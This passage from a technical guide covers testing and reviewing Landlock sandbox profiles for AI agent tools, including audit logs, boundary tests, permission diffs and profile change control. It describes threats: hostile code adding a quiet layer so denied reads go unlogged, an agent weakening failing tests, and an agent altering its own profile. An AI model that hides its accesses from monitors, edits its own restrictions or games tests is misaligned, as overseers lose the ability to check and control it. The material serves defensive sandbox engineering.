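An error code doesn't always identify which protection refused a request, but a log can. On kernels with ABI 7 or later, Landlock writes two types of audit record. These examples are shortened, with invented values:

```
type=LANDLOCK_ACCESS domain=195ba459b blockers=fs.read_file
    path="/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519"
type=LANDLOCK_DOMAIN domain=195ba459b status=allocated
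    mode=enforcing pid=300 exe="/usr/bin/launcher"
type=LANDLOCK_DOMAIN domain=195ba459b status=deallocated denials=26
```

The first record shows that Landlock blocked the tool from reading the marker, and its `blockers` field lists the missing rights. The second identifies the program that created the domain. It appears with the domain's first logged denial, so a domain that blocks nothing has no such record. The third appears when the domain ends.

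According to Salaün, the `denials` count includes refusals that the kernel didn't log. On Linux 7.3, Landlock should refuse 25 of the original 57 cases. The seccomp filter refuses six, and the other two concern the descriptor and the environment variable. A count below 25 means something else refused an action that Landlock should have blocked. In the example, the extra denial could be `pytest` trying to create its usual symbolic link.

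By default, the audit log omits denials for any program that the launcher starts, so the launcher needs the `LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON` flag described earlier. Other settings and conditions can also hide evidence:

| Setting or condition | What the audit log omits | Do trace events show it? |
|---|---|---|
| `LOG_SAME_EXEC_OFF` | Denials in the launcher's child before it starts the tool | Yes |
| `LOG_SUBDOMAINS_OFF` on the session profile | Denials by the tool profiles nested inside it | Yes |
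| A quiet rule | Selected rights on a file or directory and everything below it | Yes |
| `quiet_scoped` | Selected denials for signals or abstract sockets | Yes |
| A full audit queue | Any denial | Yes |
| A permission check that the kernel never reports | That denial, which `denials` doesn't count either | No |

The setting that turns off logging for nested domains matters most for an agent. If the session profile uses it, the log omits every access that the tool profiles refuse, even if those profiles have logging on. Salaün recommends reading this setting from the runtime configuration instead of hardcoding it. A test run can then disable it and log these refusals.

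Quiet rules are useful for keeping expected refusals from filling the audit log, and they never allow an access. However, the kernel follows the quiet settings of the innermost layer that refused the request, and a tool can add its own layer. Hostile code could therefore add a layer that quietly denies access to the SSH key, then try to read the key. The read would fail, as it would have without the new layer, but it wouldn't be logged, so an empty log doesn't prove that the tool never tried a forbidden access.

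### Checking the ruleset with trace events

Trace events can show what the launcher gave the kernel, which helps when another protection hides a mistake. The `landlock_create_ruleset` event lists the handled file rights, network rights and scopes. In an example from Salaün, the network and scope lists are empty because the sandbox restricts only files. The same output for the test runner would show if `CONNECT_TCP` was missing.

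The event for a new domain includes the ruleset's ID, which ends with the number of rules the launcher added. In Salaün's example, which grants access to six paths, that number is 6. For the test runner it should be 11, so 10 would mean that the launcher had skipped a rule. A separate event for each rule can show whether the rule is on the right directory, which the count doesn't show.

Another event records whether the domain applies to the whole process, which is useful to check for a session profile. If `complete` and `process_wide` are both 1, no thread was left out.

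For a refused signal, a trace event also gives the domain of the target process. This should be 0 for the harness's sleeping process, because that process has no sandbox. The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/include/trace/events/landlock.h* (2026) notes that only trace events contain this information, because the change did not alter the audit format.

The harness needs elevated privileges to read either the audit log or trace events. It can have them in a disposable virtual machine, but on a shared build server it may have to rely on error codes.

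### How existing sandboxes test themselves

Wang and Zheng's ten checks of Sandlock include four pairs of the kind described above:

| Subject | Must fail | Must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A file outside the granted paths | A file inside them |
| Writing | A file outside the granted paths | A file inside them |
| Connecting | A host that isn't on the list | A host on the list |
| Pipeline stages | Reading private data without a grant | The same read with a grant |

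The other two exceed limits on processes and memory. All ten passed, but only on one workstation with Linux 6.18, which has ABI 7. Sandlock also accepts ABI 6, so the checks didn't cover the oldest ABI it supports. They also didn't test signals, abstract sockets or inherited descriptors. They are a good start at showing that the main features work, but would miss many of the changes in the mutation example.

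GitLab explains how to test its agent sandbox by running a flow that prints evidence of how the sandbox behaves. The flow tests the real runner, image and network rules together. This is useful because a project's list of allowed domains interacts with group and installation-wide settings, so the result is hard to predict by reading the rules.

The runner's log, as GitLab shows it, includes the sandbox's file settings. Besides the rules described earlier, these settings forbid writing to the directory that holds the sandbox's own settings. Each rule could become a pair of test cases. The flow should also exit with an error when a forbidden action succeeds, because printed evidence helps only if somebody reads it.

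A successful flow is evidence only for the configuration it ran in. According to GitLab, its default image runs as root, while its hardened image runs as an ordinary user and needs permission from the runner's host to create user namespaces. Each image therefore needs its own test. The flow also can't test the project's set-up script, which runs before the sandbox starts.

The `codex sandbox` command runs a chosen program in Codex's sandbox. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's article on the sandbox, gives an example that uses the command to confine a tool server. The command is convenient for boundary tests because the developer chooses exactly what to run, with no model involved.

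A test in which the developer supplies the correct writable directory skips the code that turns a model's tool call into a profile. Such a test would have missed the flaw in which Codex took the writable directory from the model's request. The test harness should therefore also send the host program tool calls with working directories outside the project and confirm that the writable area stays the same.

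Hazmat, an open-source tool that runs agents under a separate user account, combines a small test with a formal model. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a demonstration that turns networking off, writes a file to a throwaway project and tries to read a private key in the user's real home directory. The write succeeds and the read fails. A comparison afterwards confirms that the new file is the only change to the project.

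About 5.5% of Hazmat's code is a specification in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave so that software can check the description. Such a check can cover every sequence of steps in the model, including ones a tester wouldn't think of. This could be valuable for a launcher, where running steps in the wrong order might start the tool before the restrictions apply. However, the check doesn't cover the program that users install, which is separate Go code. A mistake there could allow access that the model forbids, so the program would still need boundary tests.

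### Faults that a passing suite can miss

None of the 57 test cases attacks the kernel, so they could all pass on a machine where any program can become root. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that an automated system found 948 distinct flaws that let a program become root in the latest kernel in October 2026. Each exploit cost $1,279 on average. When the scan and manual analysis finished after ten days, the kernel's main source tree had fixes for 61 of the flaws.

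The targets were machines with a standard desktop system, so the figure doesn't show how many exploits would work from inside a sandbox. A seccomp filter that refuses `io_uring` and new namespaces should block access to some of the vulnerable code. Other exploits may depend only on system calls that every Python program needs, so the developer has to install kernel updates even if the profile passes every test.

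Faults that depend on timing are also hard to catch. If a race lets a forbidden access through once in 1,000 attempts, running the test 1,000 times has only a 63% chance of finding it. A developer should review the design for races, as well as repeat the test, for any code that checks a request before the kernel acts on it, such as a supervisor.

Boundary tests also can't show whether a permitted action is safe. In a suite for the default Codex profile, a successful write to `node_modules` would correctly count as a pass, although OpenAI warns that altered code there may later run outside the sandbox. Similarly, GitLab points out that an agent that takes over an allowed service can use that service's own connections. A test that only checks whether the first connection succeeds won't show where the service can connect next.

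## Reviewing profile changes before release

The test-runner profile may be correct when the developer finishes it, but eventually a new dependency will need a file that the profile denies. The test run will fail, and somebody will ask for an exception. Few people ever ask to remove a permission, so after a year of small exceptions the tool may have far more access than anybody would have agreed to at the start.

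### Why profiles widen

Administrators of ordinary systems face the same pressure. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) cites anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access when they clear a denial. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) identifies uninformative logs as one of the main causes. Someone who sees only "permission denied" can't tell which permission is missing, and granting access to a whole directory is quicker than finding out. Landlock's audit records help because they include the missing right.

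Official advice can also encourage overbroad rules. The Android Open Source Project's *Customize SELinux*, a guide for device manufacturers, recommends least privilege but also says "it is better to be overbroad and over-compatible than too restrictive", because a strict policy can break the device.

*An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) examines 16,100 changes made to Android's SELinux policy between January 2012 and August 2018. It expands every rule into "boxes", each a single combination of a process type, an object type, a class such as file or socket, and a permission. The numbers of rules and boxes both grew roughly exponentially, except between mid-2013 and mid-2015.

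An increase in the number of boxes doesn't always mean that a policy allows more access. In early 2016, Android split its media server into several services, each with fewer privileges, and the number of boxes rose sharply because every new service needed its own entries. Much of the other growth came from new hardware and features. The study therefore shows that the policy became harder to check, but it doesn't show how much of the added access was unnecessary.

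A Landlock profile for one tool may have a dozen rules, so it won't become as complex as Android's policy. But both systems deny by default and rely on people to add exceptions, so the pressure to widen them is similar. An agent may increase that pressure because it keeps changing the code that the tool runs. How quickly agent profiles widen in practice is unknown.

### Comparing what two versions allow

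One Android commit reduced the policy from 1,000 rules to 200 but raised the number of boxes from 214,000 to 2,315,000. To stop the base policy from producing denials, the commit put every type of process into an "unconfined domain" with access to almost everything. A reviewer who looked only at the text would have seen fewer rules and could have missed the increase in access.

A review should therefore compare the permissions that each version produces. With the symbols from Landlock's decision rule, the set *E* of path-and-right pairs that a profile allows is:

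```
E = { (p, r) : in every layer i,  r ∉ Hᵢ  or  r ∈ ⋃ Gᵢ(x) }
                                  (union over x in P(p))
added   = E_new \ E_old
removed = E_old \ E_new
```

The condition *r ∉ Hᵢ* covers the rights that a layer doesn't handle. If somebody deletes `READ` from both the handled rights and the rules, the profile gets shorter, but the comparison lists every file on the disk as an addition. Deleting a rule may not remove any access. Im and colleagues found one Android permission that came from 23 separate rules, so tightening any one of them would have had no effect. Ports, sockets, system calls, environment variables and inherited descriptors need separate lists.

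*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison for web servers. Its system, ACtest, sends the same requests under the old and new configurations and lists those whose results differ. In one case, an administrator had added two database dumps to a website and a rule to block public access to them. The rule covered names ending in `.sql`, but one dump ended in `.sql.gz`, so the change exposed account information even though it added a restriction.

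ACtest can replay past requests or try every combination of user, file and action. In tests on five real systems, trying every combination found all the effects of changes the researchers had deliberately introduced, while replaying past requests found at most 80%. The gap matters more for an agent's tool, because hostile code will try paths that no earlier run has opened. The comparison should therefore cover every path on a reference machine with realistic contents. On an empty build server, a rule that exposes the whole home directory would appear to add almost no access.

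### A one-line change

Suppose the file editor may read the whole project but write only in `src`. The agent can't update a version number in `pyproject.toml`, so somebody changes one line:

```
- EDIT, CREATE, DELETE   /home/dev/project/src
+ EDIT, CREATE, DELETE   /home/dev/project
```

`EDIT` stands for two rights on each file. `CREATE` and `DELETE` together stand for four rights on each directory. With invented but plausible file counts, the comparison gives:

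| Part of the project | Files | Directories | Pairs added | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src` | 120 | 15 | 0 (it already had 300) | No change |
| `.vscode` | 2 | 1 | 8 | Refuse, because editor tasks run outside the sandbox |
| `.git` | 900 | 250 | 2,800 | Refuse, because Git hooks do too |
| `.venv` | 6,000 | 700 | 14,800 | Refuse, because the developer's editor runs these packages |
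| `tests` | 80 | 10 | 200 | Ask, because the agent could weaken a failing test |
| The top level | 6 | 1 | 16 | Allow only the two pairs for `pyproject.toml` |

The change adds 17,824 pairs, about 60 times as many as the editor had before, but the request needs only two. If the editor saves files in place, a rule for `pyproject.toml` alone is enough. The table groups the pairs because 17,824 lines are too many to read. It shouldn't rank the groups by size, since the eight pairs in `.vscode` could do more harm than the 200 in `tests`.

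Every addition needs a reason and a reviewer's name. "Fixes the build" is too vague as a reason. The request should name the file and the task that needs it, so a later reviewer can tell whether the task still needs the file.

An earlier edition of GitLab's sandbox documentation allowed writes to `/tmp/gitlab_duo_agent_platform`, while the current one allows them throughout `/tmp`. This change probably adds little risk for GitLab, because a flow normally runs in a container with little else in `/tmp`, but the risk would be greater on a developer's laptop.

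Reviewers also have to compare the combined result of all the files that contribute to a profile. In OpenAI's published settings for its own use of Codex, one file permits only the read-only and workspace modes, and another adds `~/development` to the writable directories. A reviewer who checked only the permitted modes would miss that every repository in `~/development` is writable.

### Rules that no release may break

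Reviewers make mistakes, particularly when a release is late. Android's SELinux policy therefore contains `neverallow` rules, which make the policy fail to compile if another rule grants the access they forbid. Android's compatibility tests apply the same checks to manufacturers' versions of the policy. The `neverallow` rules don't block anything on the device, since SELinux already denies whatever no rule allows.

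One such rule allows only four system components to trace any process. The Android Open Source Project says that a manufacturer who runs into this rule has often included something that doesn't belong in a consumer product, and should remove it. Another rule limits most processes to executing code from the system partition. Manufacturers usually resolve a violation by moving the code there, again without changing the rule.

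Four similar rules would suit agent tools:

| Rule | What the check looks for in the expanded profile | If a tool seems to need the access |
|---|---|---|
| No tool may change what runs or sets permissions outside the sandbox | Any right to edit, create, delete or replace profiles, the launcher, agent settings, Git hooks or shell start-up files | A person makes the change |
| No tool may read stored credentials | `READ_FILE` on key, token and password files | A proxy adds the credential to approved requests |
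| No tool may reach a service that can act with the user's permissions | A route to the container daemon, SSH agent or session bus | A separate, trusted tool accepts narrow requests |
| No kind of access may stay uncontrolled | Any right that the ruleset doesn't handle and no other mechanism restricts | The profile names the mechanism that replaces Landlock |

The check should include protected files that don't exist yet, such as a missing settings file.

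The test-runner profile meets all four rules on Linux 7.3. Codex's default workspace profile would break the second rule because it allows reading across the disk. A team that needs such broad read access could adopt a weaker version of that rule, in which no tool can both read credentials and access the network.

Some exceptions are unavoidable, and writing them into the rule makes them easy to find. For example, a rule in the Android Open Source Project's policy restricts a storage area used for updates, but lifts the check on debugging builds because some devices use that area for tests. Changing one of the four rules should require approval from someone other than the usual profile approver, or a busy reviewer may just add another exception.

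### Changes outside the profile

A tool's access can change while its profile stays exactly the same.

| What changes | Possible effect | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version | The tool loads plugins from the project or starts other programs, using rights it never used before | Record its accesses again |
| Base image | Allowed directories contain new files, or links lead elsewhere | Expand the profile on the new image |
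| Kernel | An older one lacks some restrictions; a newer one has rights that the launcher doesn't handle | Expand the profile and run the boundary tests on that kernel |
| Launcher | It passes on another environment variable, leaves a file open or drops a right for compatibility | Run the boundary tests and compare the start-up records |
| Default working directory | `.` leads to a different directory | Expand the profile from the new directory |

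Xiang and colleagues found a serious example of a problem caused by new files in an image for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The administrator had installed an extension that included a testing script, and no access rule covered the script. Anyone could reach it, and an attacker could use it to run code on the server.

A release should therefore record the versions of the tool, image, kernel and launcher along with the profile. If any of them changes, an automatic job can repeat the comparison and the boundary tests. Updates that produce no additions don't need a reviewer.

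### Who may edit a profile

The agent may propose a change to its profile, but it must not be able to put it into effect. GitLab enforces this on its agent platform by reading the configuration only from the default branch. According to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*, the platform ignores copies on other branches, even when a flow runs from one of them, so an agent's edit on its own branch has no effect before a merge.

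This works only if the agent can't merge the change itself. Flows run under the identity of the user who triggered them, so a project should require someone else's approval. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* relies on protected branches and merge request approvals, and GitLab recommends requiring a security reviewer's approval for this file.

Reading the default branch from a local copy of the repository offers less protection, because a tool that can write to `.git` can change what that branch contains. On a laptop, the launcher should read profiles from a directory that is outside the project and that no tool can write to.

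GitLab also limits who can loosen its rules on which tools an agent may use without asking. Only a group's owner can set the group's rules, and a project's rules must be at least as strict. Similarly, a tool's Landlock profile can never add to the access that the session profile allows. The person who edits one tool's profile shouldn't also be able to change the session profile on their own.

### Staged release and rollback

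A flow that reads its configuration only from the default branch can't try a change before somebody merges it. In GitLab's main repository, one merged update broke the agent flows, and GitLab had to revert it. According to GitLab's *[FF] `dap_agent_config_candidate`*, the developers then added a second, candidate configuration file. It has no effect until somebody switches it on for the project, and switching it off restores the old configuration without a new deployment.

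GitLab plans to track the share of flows that finish, the length of the set-up step, and configuration errors. It expects a broken image or set-up script to fail on the first run. A missing file permission can take much longer to notice, because only some runs may need the file.

These signals reveal only a profile that is too strict, so the boundary tests and the permission comparison have to come before the trial.

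Android's guide suggests starting a new policy in permissive mode, which logs denials without enforcing them. For an agent's tool, permissive mode belongs in a disposable virtual machine, like the unrestricted recordings. A developer tightening a profile can test it more safely with Landlock by having the launcher keep enforcing the old profile and add the new one as a further layer on some runs. A mistake in the new profile can then break the tool but can't widen its access.

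Trials also miss failures on machines outside the trial. OpenAI offered Codex's bubblewrap sandbox as an option for five weeks before making it the default, and the sandbox still failed on some Ubuntu machines afterwards.

The developer should practise the rollback before the release. According to GitLab's instructions, the command to turn off the candidate configuration has to name the project, because a general command leaves it on for that project. With Landlock, tools that are already running keep their old rules, so withdrawing an overly broad profile means stopping them. Rollback doesn't recover anything the tool has read or undo its changes, so the developer may also have to replace credentials and inspect files.

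### Exceptions that expire

An end date makes somebody decide whether a permission is still necessary. The entry for the change to `pyproject.toml` might look like this:

```
tool:      file-editor
grant:     EDIT on /home/dev/project/pyproject.toml
reason:    agent updates dependency versions for the Python 3.14 move
requested: R. Silva
approved:  M. Okafor
expires:   2027-02-28
```

After an added permission's expiry date, the launcher leaves out its rule. This may interrupt the agent, so the launcher should warn the owner a week or two earlier. Only added permissions should expire, because the tool would gain access if a read-only mount or a system-call restriction expired.

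Expiry dates suit rules added for migrations or debugging, and permissions that somebody granted before finding a narrower solution. Rules for permanent needs, such as reading the standard library, don't require them. Putting an expiry date on every rule would produce a stream of renewals that people approve without reading.

Android's unconfined domain shows how long a temporary exception can last even when its owner plans to remove it. Google said in the original commit message that it would tighten the domain later, but the work took about a year and a half.

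### Is the delay worth it?

Errors in unreviewed configurations seem to be common. Xiang and colleagues tested 193 public configurations of web applications and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. Maintainers had confirmed 54 and fixed 44. These were images for web servers, so the error rate for agent profiles could be quite different. The results still suggest that comparing effective permissions finds mistakes that maintainers have missed.

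The main drawback of review is the wait, which may tempt a developer to turn off the sandbox. It makes sense to require review only for changes that add access. A change that adds no access can go out once the tests pass, and the automatic check can reject a change that breaks one of the four rules before it reaches a reviewer.

Better evidence would come from comparing reviewers who see the expanded permissions with reviewers who see only the text, and counting the errors each group misses. *Multiview* comes close. It describes a system that suggests narrow fixes for a denied request and reports how each would affect the rest of the system. In a trial, 20 people used it on five real access problems, but they were diagnosing denials rather than approving somebody else's change. Until somebody studies how people review such changes, a team can at least record how long each review takes and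 how many proposed permissions the reviewer removes.
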